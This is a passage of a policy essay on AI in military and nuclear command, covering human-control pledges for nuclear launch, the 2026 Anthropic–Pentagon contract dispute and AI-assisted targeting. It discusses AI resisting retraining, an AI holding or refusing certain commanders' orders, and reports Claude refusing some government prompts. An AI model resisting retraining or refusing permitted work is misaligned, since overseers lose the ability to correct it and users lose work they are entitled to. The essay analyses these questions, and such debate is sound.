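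A plotter might retrain the model first. Davidson includes the conflict between accepting retraining and preventing harm among his hard cases. An AI that resists retraining would be dangerous if its judgement were faulty, but one that always accepts retraining will refuse only as long as the people who can retrain it want it to. This protection is better placed outside the model, in rules that stop commanders from changing it on their own. A company can provide some of this protection by prohibiting certain uses of its model, but it can also lift the prohibition.

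Davidson's second version of the case is about who decides what is legal. Rennick now presents a memorandum in which the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions bind the executive branch, concludes that the deployment is lawful. The AI finds the reasoning unsound, but it doesn't know that the head of the office is Rennick's associate. It may be helping a coup if it obeys, but refusing would mean that a machine had overruled the legal authority a human officer would normally follow.

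Requiring an AI to obey every order and giving it a general right to refuse both look unacceptable. A more limited rule would name a few acts in advance, such as sending forces against the legislature or the courts, and have the AI hold any such order until a second office confirms it. The commander must not be able to appoint or dismiss the people in that office. This rule keeps the more useful part of Kehler's answer, that he was not ready to proceed, and adds the next step, which he could not describe. The usual objection in the nuclear case, that there is too little time, has little force here because no foreign attack would require using the army against the legislature or the courts within minutes.

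Such a rule still depends on identifying the dangerous order. In another of Davidson's scenarios, the armed forces are fully automated, but thousands of officers each control a separate part. Someone then lawfully orders an AI to put every part under the control of a single terminal. Because no one has ordered an attack and the order is legal, an AI that refused only illegal orders would have to comply. Congress could forbid the consolidation beforehand, but once the terminal existed, dividing control again would require the cooperation of whoever held it.

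## The rule that only humans may order a nuclear launch

Several governments have promised that a person, not a machine, will make any decision to use nuclear weapons. These similar-sounding promises cover different parts of the process, and most leave out the warnings and advice a leader receives before deciding.

### From a joint promise to a proposed law

The United States, Britain and France made the broadest commitment in 2022, in a joint paper for a United Nations conference on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised to maintain "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. As Shanahan points out, the paper doesn't mention AI, but it is still relevant to AI because missile warnings and lists of strike options both inform a decision. The word "involvement" weakens the commitment, because an officer who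 watches a program rate a warning is involved even if he can't check the rating.

An early draft of the State Department's declaration on military AI repeated the promise as good practice. According to Shanahan, the final version did not mention nuclear weapons.

In Lima in November 2024, President Biden and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This wording is narrower than the 2022 promise, since it covers the decision but not the information behind it. It also doesn't specify which human must have control. Control by a duty officer in a bunker would satisfy it, so the Soviet Perimeter system, with its small crew, might have complied. The understanding isn't binding, and Biden had only two months left in office. Shanahan calls it an opening move and doubts anyone can yet tell whether later administrations will follow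 through.

The next month, Congress included a different version in section 1638 of the US defence act for 2025. The section makes it American policy that AI should not compromise how the weapons work, the checks that prove an order genuine, or "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear weapons. This mainly protects the steps after the president decides, such as crews authenticating the order and turning the keys. The section states a policy and sets no penalty.

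In late 2025 the UN General Assembly asked nuclear-armed states to keep command systems that use AI under human control, and to ensure that these systems don't start a decision to use nuclear weapons on their own. More than 110 countries voted in favour, and fewer than ten, including the United States and Russia, voted against. The American vote is hard to read as support for automated launch, given section 1638. A government can accept human control and still not want the Assembly to set terms for a command system whose details it keeps secret.

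The most recent text is a proposed ban in U.S. *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the version of the 2027 defence act that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June.

| Text | What must stay in human hands | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| US, British and French paper, 2022 | Actions critical to informing or carrying out the decision | Political promise |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Political understanding |
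| Section 1638, 2024 | Actions that carry out the president's decision | Statement of American policy |
| General Assembly resolution, 2025 | Control of command systems that use AI, and the start of any decision on nuclear use | Non-binding request |
| Senate committee text, 2026 | The decision to start a launch or detonation | Proposed ban on the secretary of defense |

The wording hasn't grown steadily stronger. The proposed law would have the most force, but it covers less than the promise of 2022.

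China has accepted the principle in its narrow form. Russia joined neither the 2022 paper nor the 2024 understanding, although an American official had publicly urged both countries in May 2024 to match the 2022 promise. The nuclear doctrine that Russia revised that November reserves the decision for its president. The doctrine establishes who has authority, but Perimeter existed for the case in which no such person was alive. In 2026 the Senate committee asked the Pentagon for a briefing on its efforts to engage both countries on nuclear risks, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Summary* (2026).

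None of these governments can check whether another is keeping its word. They can count missile silos by satellite, but they can't see whether the officer in a command post is free to reject the software's output. Shanahan warns that the mere belief that a rival is reducing human oversight could be destabilising. A public promise may ease that fear a little, though a government planning to break the rule would make the same promise.

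### What the Senate committee wrote

The requirement that only humans order a nuclear launch is one sentence in a long set of rules for autonomous weapons and military AI. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), most of the language came from a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the Republican majority accepted it. Members of both parties sought a similar requirement in 2023.

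The committee's text would make it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, with appropriate human oversight. It would also put into law much of the review process in Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomous weapons. Senior officials would have to review a system before development and again before the forces received it. Their approval would last three years and extend to any "substantially similar variant". Developers may update AI software every few months, so whoever judged whether a new version was similar enough would decide whether it needed a new review.

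Commanders would need to be able to supervise and stop a weapon, but only "to the maximum extent practicable" and, for several of these duties, "when appropriate given system design". A manufacturer could weaken the requirement by designing a weapon that nobody can supervise once it is running. The Pentagon's testing office would have to confirm that systems work against a thinking enemy. The Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

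The text forbids the secretary of defense to use autonomy or AI for "the decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The ban would cover even a system like Perimeter, which relied on simple sensors and contained no AI in the modern sense, because the committee defined autonomy as any capability that makes an action automatic. The text exempts some defensive weapons from its general rules because they must respond to sudden mass attacks, but it doesn't exempt them from the launch ban. A nuclear-armed interceptor therefore could not fire on its own, even though Eisenhower's best case for giving advance permission was in air defence.

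The ban also has gaps:

- It binds the secretary of defense, not the president. A president who asked a commercial chatbot or an intelligence agency's model whether to strike would not be breaking it.
- The text as a whole applies only to lethal autonomous weapons and to AI used in choosing and engaging targets. Missile-warning software judges whether an attack is under way and doesn't choose targets, so it would probably fall outside.
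- Congress could make an exception in any other law.
- A closing clause says the section should not prevent the rapid deployment of military AI "in a national security crisis" and calls the rules "temporary in nature" until the technology matures.

The closing clause is hard to reconcile with a ban on automated launch, because a president considering using nuclear weapons would almost certainly be facing a national security crisis. Lawyers could argue that a specific ban outweighs a general clause, but a court would be unlikely to settle the matter in time.

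Another provision would fill the gap in record-keeping that the 1980 false alarms exposed at NORAD. The committee wanted a central register of AI failures and near misses, modelled on airline reporting systems, including cases where a system picked the wrong target but nobody fired. However, if the text does not cover warning software, another false alarm like those of 1980 might never enter the register.

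Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed a wider ban on 2 June, in a separate bill that would keep AI out of the targeting of nuclear weapons. The committee left that ban out of the defence bill, which it approved by 18 votes to 9, with Gillibrand and eight other Democrats against.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* describes a House committee plan that would make the Pentagon write or revise guidelines for AI intended to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force, including software that helps plan operations or suggests targets. Unlike the Senate's launch ban, the plan addresses AI's influence on decisions, but it calls for guidelines rather than a prohibition and concerns the use of force in general.

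On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) published a negotiated text that merges its own bill with the one the House passed in July. The merged bill is called the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The committee's leaders did not list in their announcement which AI provisions they had kept. The June ban will bind the Pentagon only if the enacted version includes it.

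### Five places for AI in nuclear command

American doctrine divides nuclear command and control into five functions. The definitions below are Shanahan's. The uses of AI are illustrations, not known systems.

| Function | What it includes | A possible use of AI | Would a rule that humans decide on launch cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force management | Assigning, training, deploying and maintaining the forces | Predicting which missiles need repair | No |
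| Planning | Writing and changing plans for using the weapons | Matching weapons to targets | No |
| Situation monitoring | Collecting and assessing information on forces, targets and world events | Rating a missile warning | Only under the 2022 wording |
| Decision-making | Assessment, review and consultation on nuclear use | Ranking the options for the president | Only the final choice |
| Force direction | Carrying out decisions to launch, stop, destroy or disable weapons | Checking that an order is genuine | A launch, but not clearly a failure to launch |

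Planning may be the easiest function to overlook. Officers have plenty of time to check what a program suggests, but a mistake they miss could stay in the president's book of strike options for years. An AI system that helped write those options would shape the president's choice even if no computer were in use when he made it.

Software used in force direction could wrongly reject a genuine order or disable a weapon, a problem that the promises of human control barely address. Such a failure would not violate the Biden–Xi understanding, because it would not launch anything, but it would leave the country unable to retaliate. Section 1638 comes closest to addressing this problem because it mentions the validation of orders.

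The table also makes the functions look more separate than they are. The Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and many other military networks feed information into them. Shanahan worries that an error in one model will spread to the others. Suppose a program that sorts satellite images for conventional forces mistakes a fuel truck for a missile launcher. A language model then includes the launcher in a summary of enemy movements, and a third program raises its estimate of the chance of attack. An officer sees three consistent results, although all three depend on one misread image.

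An enemy could cause such errors deliberately. Shanahan's examples are faked video of a leader's statement in a crisis and disinformation tailored to the signs that warning staff look for.

AI could make a nuclear launch more likely even if it had no role in nuclear command. If one country used AI to track another's submarines and mobile missile launchers, the second country might doubt that its forces would survive a first strike. Its leaders would then have more reason to fire early, although a person would still make that decision.

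Shanahan supports using AI where an error is unlikely to affect a launch decision, such as in warhead design and weapon safety. For other uses, he wants studies that trace how AI anywhere in the armed forces could influence a nuclear decision, including the most likely and the most dangerous routes. He also wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

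Disclosing AI use is a sensible minimum, but I doubt the disclosure would still be useful by the time it reached the president. An analyst may mark one paragraph of a paper as AI-assisted, and a colleague may then condense twenty such papers into a page. If everything ends up with the same label, it no longer helps anyone decide what to distrust. It would be more useful to disclose which conclusions depend on AI and whether anyone has confirmed them from another source.

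### Faster decisions or better ones

The American nuclear command intends to use AI for everything except the decision itself. General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that STRATCOM would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making" and that AI would remain subordinate to human authority. Six months later, in an article that quotes this testimony, Shanahan wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. The two statements are consistent only if Cotton meant planning and analysis outside the formal procedure, where AI could still influence the decision.

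Cotton's word "accelerate" deserves more attention than the assurance that follows it. Shanahan thinks the danger of greatly speeding up nuclear decisions probably outweighs the benefits. But speed can help or harm, depending on who gets the time it saves. If software cuts the time to confirm a warning from five minutes to one, the president could have four more minutes to think, or officers could ask for an earlier decision.

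There is a serious case for letting AI advise the president too. An AI system could answer his questions about casualties, point out if radar data doesn't support a satellite warning, or describe what would happen if he waited. Opponents have to compare the system with the one-minute briefing he might otherwise get rather than with a calm discussion among experts.

The benefit of a more accurate warning system depends on how much people come to trust it. Suppose a new warning program cuts the number of false alarms from 10,000 to 1,000 over a very long period. If leaders remain as sceptical as before, the risk of a launch on a false alarm falls to a tenth of what it was. If the program's good record makes them ten times as likely to act on each alarm, the whole gain disappears, and if it makes them twenty times as likely, the risk doubles. These figures are invented, but they show why engineers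 have to test the people who use a warning system, as well as its software, to establish that it is safer.

Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, two specialists on military AI, wrote in 2024 that AI can fail without warning in situations unlike those it was trained on. An AI adviser that recommended a nuclear strike would be in such a situation, where its past performance is the weakest evidence of its reliability.

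One compromise would let an AI system flag a warning as possibly false but not recommend a strike. Wrongly doubting a real attack would do the United States less harm than a false alarm, because its submarines could still retaliate later. The compromise would suit a country with vulnerable forces less well, since it might lose its missiles while its leaders considered the doubt.

### Judging each use separately

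Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher on technology and security, has argued for weighing the costs and benefits of each nuclear use of AI separately. This makes more sense than a single rule for everything from spare parts to missile warning. A program that predicts when a missile needs repair can be wrong without much harm because a technician will inspect the missile, but officials may have only minutes to catch an error in a program that rates an attack warning. The main weakness of Lin's approach is that errors can combine. Officials could approve twenty uses that are each reasonable and never examine their combined effect. The civilian Atomic Energy Commission lost custody of the bomb through a similar series of small decisions.

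Alice Saltini and Yanliang Pan have proposed setting a numerical limit on the risk of accidental launch, as regulators do for severe accidents at nuclear power plants. A government could then use AI wherever the total risk stayed below the limit. The proposal is attractive because the limit would also cover human error. A command system with badly trained officers could exceed the limit even if it complied with a rule requiring human control.

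No government could prove from experience alone that its annual risk of an accidental launch was below a strict limit. When no accident has occurred, the usual statistical rule puts the highest plausible annual risk at about three divided by the number of years observed. Eighty years without an accidental launch are therefore consistent with an annual risk as high as about 4 percent. Showing that the risk was below one in ten million would take some 30 million years without an accident.

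Engineers would have to calculate the risk from the parts of the system instead. Suppose three safeguards must all fail before an accidental launch, and each fails in one of every 200 emergencies. If the failures are independent, all three will fail in one of every eight million emergencies. But suppose a single fault, such as an error in a model that all three rely on, also disables all of them in one of every 10,000 emergencies. The overall risk becomes about 800 times as high. The accuracy of the calculation therefore depends on finding such shared faults, which is hardest in software whose workings nobody fully understands.

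I think the proposal is more useful for exposing assumptions than for setting a limit. An official who had to estimate the chance of a shared fault would at least have to explain the estimate's source. The limit would also cover only accidents, so it would exclude an unwise attack ordered by a president who had received accurate advice.

A fail-safe review is less ambitious. A government appoints a group with access to its secrets to look for ways its nuclear weapons could go off, or its command system could fail, through accident, sabotage or mistake. The United States held such a review in the early 1990s under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, and Congress ordered another in the defence act for 2022. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington organisation that works to reduce nuclear danger, has urged other nuclear states to do the same.

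A country can hold such a review without a treaty and without trusting other countries to do the same. Reviewers might have caught the flaw behind the June 1980 alarms if they had asked why a routine test message had the same format as a report of an attack. For AI, they would also need access to the intelligence and conventional systems that Shanahan worries about, and to the companies that supply the models. The drawback is that outsiders have to take the results on trust, because a government can announce that it has completed a review without revealing what problems the reviewers found or whether anyone fixed them.

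### Should the ban cover advice?

If influence is the main danger, the obvious remedy is to ban AI advice as well as AI decisions, but a complete ban would be very hard to draft. Software already helps to process sensor data, and the drafters would have to define when filtering a signal becomes advising on it. Shanahan considers AI in systems next to nuclear command "all but certain". A ban limited to NC3 would miss those systems, but extending it to all of them would cover much of the armed forces. A ban could also exclude a program that would have recognised a false alarm.

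Narrower bans are easier to defend. Gillibrand's would single out targeting, which officers can do without AI because they usually have months or years for it. A government could also forbid AI systems from recommending nuclear use during a crisis while still allowing them to detect launches and report faults. The STRATCOM commander would then have to form his own recommendation, but he might still draw on AI-written assessments, so the ban would work only alongside some form of disclosure.

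Sceptics say that the effort is unnecessary because no leader would hand the launch decision to a machine. The American record partly supports them. Truman kept the decision for himself, and his successors refused to share it even with close allies. If the sceptics are right, governments give up nothing by making these promises and will act as they would have anyway, so the effort would be better spent on warning and advice.

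Leaders have given up part of the launch decision before, when they feared they might not live to make it. Eisenhower let his commanders retaliate if they couldn't reach him, and Soviet leaders approved Perimeter for the same reason. None of them wanted to lose control of the decision while they were alive. The rule is most likely to fail where a government has the same fear. If that government had promised in calmer times to follow the rule, it would at least have to break its word or hide what it was doing before it automated a launch.

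## The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the Pentagon clashed with Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, over its refusal to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by labelling the company a risk to national security. Unlike the promises about nuclear launch, which are limits that governments set on themselves, these limits came from a supplier. Neither restriction was about nuclear weapons, but officials and commentators repeatedly argued about them in nuclear terms.

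### From contract to ultimatum

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the most detailed public chronology. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude in ways ordinary customers could not, including for offensive cyber operations, but always excluded the two disputed uses.

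That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on a new Pentagon platform, and the Pentagon asked for permission to use it "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions and kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every Pentagon contract for AI. He met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would either designate the company a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of defense work, or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

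Amodei refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), he accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but he objected to two uses of AI. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He wrote that weapons that choose and attack targets with no person involved might one day prove critical to national defence, but that current models were too unreliable. Better models could remove the objection to these weapons, but the objection to surveillance is a political judgement about what a government should be able to do to its citizens.

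The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in either use. Its case was about who makes operational decisions, and according to Fortune (2026), Parnell said it would not let "ANY company dictate the terms" of them. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, set out the formal reasons in a four-page memorandum on 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, and that the company had asked for an approval role in operational decisions. He also complained that the company had questioned how the military used Claude in an operation, apparently the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

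At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, allowing six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred anyone who did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about their latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The formal designation letter reached Anthropic that day. It was much narrower than Hegseth's post. Amodei (2026) told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it covered only their use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts.

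### The hypothetical missile attack

One conversation did particular damage. Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, reported that in early December Michael asked Amodei whether Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons would interfere if Claude could help stop hypersonic missiles heading for the United States. People familiar with the administration said Amodei answered that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack.

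A defence official gave a similar account in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026), but described an intercontinental ballistic missile and said the meeting took place in January. The official summarised Amodei's answer as "You could call us and we'd work it out." Anthropic called the story "patently false" and said that every draft of its contract language would have allowed missile defence.

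Michael repeated part of the story in a court declaration that March. He dated the meeting to 4 December and said that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would need to call "in real time" for an exception to one of their restrictions. The passage the court quotes does not mention missiles, so both sides could be partly right if Amodei offered to consider exceptions by telephone and to exempt missile defence in writing. The published accounts come from people with a stake in the dispute and differ on the date, the type of missile and the answer.

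The scenario is a good argument against having to ask a supplier for permission during an attack, because a telephone call would use up some of the few minutes available for a decision. But it gives little reason to reject a written exemption. Eisenhower dealt with the same shortage of time in air defence by giving his commanders permission in advance, and a contract can give the same kind of permission for the use of software.

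Contrary to the story, Anthropic also had no way to stop an officer from using Claude against a missile. Once the company had delivered a model to the Pentagon's systems, it could not see what the military asked Claude to do, change the model or shut it down. Its restrictions existed only in the contract, which the officer would have broken by using Claude without calling anyone. Claude itself might still have refused if its training had made it unwilling to help.

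### Two laws, two courts

The Pentagon had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. They reached opposite results.

| | Case in California | Case in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A defence procurement provision that Congress passed after a 2010 review of supply risks | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct counts as a risk | An "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a national security system | "Any person" who might sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product |
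| Ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: exclusion lawful, by two votes to one |

The California court found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had not given it a hearing first. The judge thought the government's conduct showed that it did not fear sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to use a law that would have treated Claude as essential to national defence. In April, weeks after the designation, officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos, its newest model, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun deploying it. By the time of the ruling, government lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and said the remaining difference was that they could not trust Anthropic.

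The appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, read the facts differently. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority stressed that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and that these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from performing tasks for government users. The California judge had discussed one such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The ordinary commercial model refused some prompts from the agency's staff, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

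Anthropic argued that it had no remote "kill switch". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's reply that the company shapes each new version of Claude through training, and that the Pentagon can't rely forever on old versions "trapped in amber". The majority accepted that Anthropic meant well but held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought that "manipulate", listed alongside words such as "sabotage", meant deliberate subversion, and that an open contractual restriction did not qualify. She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the government's terms or risk the same label.

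The majority identified the developer's power more accurately than Michael's memorandum did. A company that can't change a model after delivering it still decides how the next one will behave. Michael made a similar point on a podcast that Semafor quoted. He said Boeing could use Claude to build commercial jets, but he didn't want it used for fighters because he couldn't trust the outputs of a model so "wedded" to its maker's policy preferences.

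But every AI developer has this power. OpenAI, Google and xAI also train their models to behave in some ways and not others, and a supplier that accepts every contract term could still deliver a model that fails at a critical moment. The Pentagon already tests each new version of Claude before using it. The court's reasoning is a stronger argument for testing all suppliers' models, and for keeping more than one supplier, than for removing the one that stated its limits openly.

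The Washington ruling leaves the exclusion in force. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) expected the court to grant the request, because it had overturned pro-executive panels in three major cases since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as open in mid-November. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal in the California case.

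### If AI is like the bomb, who should control it?

At the World Economic Forum in January, Amodei himself had compared selling American AI chips to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, used the same comparison to argue against him in an essay that Gruber (2026) quoted on 2 March.

Thompson argues that international law depends on power. A few capabilities, such as nuclear weapons, are strong enough to limit what the United States can do, which is why it can bomb Iran but not North Korea. If a private company developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the American military, the government would have every incentive to destroy that company. Thompson accepts that current AI is nowhere near that powerful, but Amodei predicts that it will be. Thompson therefore thinks Anthropic should expect the state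 to treat it accordingly and accept a subordinate position.

Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* discusses his other argument, which is about democracy. He argues that a company that decides how its models may be used takes a power that belongs to elected officials, because voters chose the government, not Amodei. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, also said that companies should not decide such matters.

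Thompson's argument about incentives predicts how a threatened state will behave. It doesn't show that the state would be right to act that way, or that it has the legal power to do so. His argument about democracy is stronger, because it applies even if AI never becomes as powerful as a nuclear weapon. The democracy argument supports the Pentagon's freedom to choose another supplier, which Anthropic never disputed. Amodei offered several times to help the military move to a competitor. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, told The Washington Post that the solution was to cancel the contract, and that going further was an escalation.

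Altman's remark is also hard to reconcile with his own company's agreement. Rosen writes in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* that OpenAI accepted the "any lawful purposes" clause but reportedly negotiated restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and a ban on directing fully autonomous weapons. The contract is secret, so outsiders can't compare its terms with those Anthropic wanted, but OpenAI appears to have bargained over the same two uses as Anthropic while conceding the principle of any lawful use. OpenAI also opposed the designation, and a representative quoted by The Decoder said the company was working to have it removed.

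One reply to Thompson is that Amodei compared AI to nuclear weapons to argue against selling a dangerous technology to a rival, which doesn't commit him to the view that the government should own the technology. Still, a company that describes its product this way to win export controls will find it harder to insist that the product is an ordinary commercial good when the government is the customer.

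Another reply is that private companies developed AI for general use. The American government ordered, paid for and owned the first atomic bombs before Congress passed a law about them, and no one sold bombs to businesses. Claude began as a commercial product, and Anthropic's investors, including Amazon, put in billions of dollars. Banks, laboratories and schools use the same kinds of models as the military, so a state monopoly like that of 1946 would take over a technology that much of the economy already depends on. Hegseth's original order would have disrupted civilian use on a smaller scale, by stopping a defence contractor from using Claude even in work unrelated to the military.

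The reply is a persuasive argument against state ownership but a weaker one against regulation, because a technology can have peaceful uses and private owners and still need public rules. When Congress loosened the government's atomic monopoly in 1954, it let private companies own reactors but required them to hold a government licence.

If AI really did resemble the bomb, the precedent would be for Congress to decide who should be in charge, as it did in the 1946 Act after a public fight. In 2026 Hegseth tried to settle the question with a contract clause and Anthropic with a usage policy. Rosen argues that contracts are no substitute for rules on military AI. She notes that the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons is an internal directive, which the department can change without a vote in Congress. Under an "all lawful uses" clause, such a change could let the military use a model in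 more ways without a new agreement from the company.

### Contractor, scientist or custodian?

Civilian control of nuclear weapons meant that elected officials, rather than officers, decided whether to use them. When General Lemnitzer objected that Kennedy's locks might disable weapons in a war, he was resisting a limit set by an elected president. Michael's fear that Claude might stop working in battle is a similar objection, but here officials appointed by an elected president were resisting a limit set by a company. Anthropic's leaders are civilians only in that they are not soldiers, so the history of civilian control gives them no authority over the Pentagon.

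That history gives the government weaker support on surveillance. Truman and his successors were deciding who could order an attack on a foreign enemy. Amodei's first objection, which has no close equivalent in the nuclear record, concerned what the government may do to Americans. Congress and the courts normally set limits on that.

Anthropic can be compared to the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian body that controlled the military's access to nuclear weapons. But the commission had that role by statute. Anthropic had no statutory role and had already handed over the copies of its models that the Pentagon was using, so it kept custody only of its own copies and its unreleased models. Rosen reports that OpenAI's agreement limits the Pentagon to models running in the cloud and places OpenAI's engineers inside the department. Depending on who runs those computers, OpenAI could have more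 practical control over its model than Anthropic ever had, even though it gave way on "all lawful uses."

Anthropic has also presented itself as an expert with objections, a role that nuclear scientists took before it. In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard and dozens of colleagues petitioned Truman not to use the bomb on Japan without first giving it a chance to surrender. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, later advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Truman overruled him, and in 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission revoked his security clearance, partly because of that advice. The Energy Department annulled the decision in 2022 because the process had been unfair. His treatment is an uncomfortable precedent for the designation, since both times officials applied a security label to someone whose advice they had rejected. Unlike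 these scientists, who could only advise, Anthropic can decline to supply its next model.

Supporters of refusal sometimes cite a more dramatic example, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in fact disobeyed no orders. A summary of one episode in StationLM's *Dwarkesh Podcast* credits him with preventing nuclear war and wrongly describes him as having "refused orders". Anthropic did not disobey an order either, but turned down a term in a contract.

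Anthropic is most like a contractor, but of a kind the 1946 Act ruled out by keeping ownership with the state. It owns its models, sells them to the public and decides how to train their successors. The Pentagon was free to stop buying from Anthropic, as even the California judge agreed. But an ordinary purchase could not give the Pentagon a say in how the next model would behave, a problem the government avoided in 1946 by owning everything.

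### Steps towards a state monopoly

The government used other powers over AI companies in 2026, including export controls. A June export-control order made Anthropic briefly withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Officials had in effect decided who could use the models, as the Atomic Energy Commission once decided who could have fissionable material. But the order was temporary, and Anthropic owned the models throughout.

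In early December, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research after the companies told the government about weaknesses they had found. The request is closer to the "born secret" rule of 1946, but the agency could only ask for a pause. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings but did not announce a pause.

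With the designation in March, Hegseth ordered Claude removed from the Pentagon's systems but left it in Anthropic's hands, whereas the 1946 Act had brought atomic technology under state control. Using the Defense Production Act, as he threatened to do, would have been closer to the 1946 model because it would have forced Anthropic to supply the military on the government's terms.

In 1946 Congress gave one civilian commission authority over nuclear ownership, production and secrecy. The 2026 interventions came from three parts of the executive branch, which used procurement law, export controls and a private request. An AI company that wanted to know what the government could demand would have had to ask each of them separately, and the courts had not yet agreed on the answer.

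## AI and human approval in the 2026 war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, the day after President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out Claude. American forces still used Claude in the attack, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military*.

Anthropic's two disputed restrictions did not rule out this use, because people still approved the targets. But an officer can approve a target without anyone having checked that it is correctly identified on the list.

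### From data to a list of targets

The main targeting system was the Maven Smart System, made by the American software company Palantir. Press accounts describe roughly three steps:

1. Satellites, intercepted communications and other sources feed data into the software.
2. AI tools search the data for possible targets, and Maven recommends sites to attack.
3. Officers review the recommendations and decide which sites to strike.

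Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, citing several sources, that Claude was among the tools used in the second step. That step shapes the third, because officers mainly judge what the software shows them. An officer can reject a bad entry on the list but is unlikely to notice a reason for doubt that the software left out.

The military may also have used Claude for nuclear work. CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* describes an internal Pentagon memo that hinted at a role for Anthropic's AI in areas including nuclear weapons and missile defence. This isn't evidence that a model had any part in a launch decision.

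### How long could each review take?

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to a Washington Post figure cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026, Military Times). A single officer approving all of them without a break would have had about 86 seconds for each.

A real headquarters would divide the work. The table gives an illustrative calculation with invented staff numbers. It assumes exactly 1,000 targets, all reviewed within the same 24 hours by people who share the work evenly and do nothing else.

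| Reviewers on duty at any time | Time per target if one person checks it | Time per target if two people each check it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 50 | 72 minutes | 36 minutes |
| 100 | 144 minutes | 72 minutes |

The weakest assumption is that all the reviews took place on the first day. Armed forces usually prepare target lists before a war, and ten people working eight hours a day for 30 days could have spent 144 minutes on each target. Livingstone writes that the software generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours, so other targets may have come from earlier lists.

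The pace of the strikes therefore doesn't prove that officers rushed their reviews. They would have had the least time to review targets that appeared during the day, such as a moving missile launcher.

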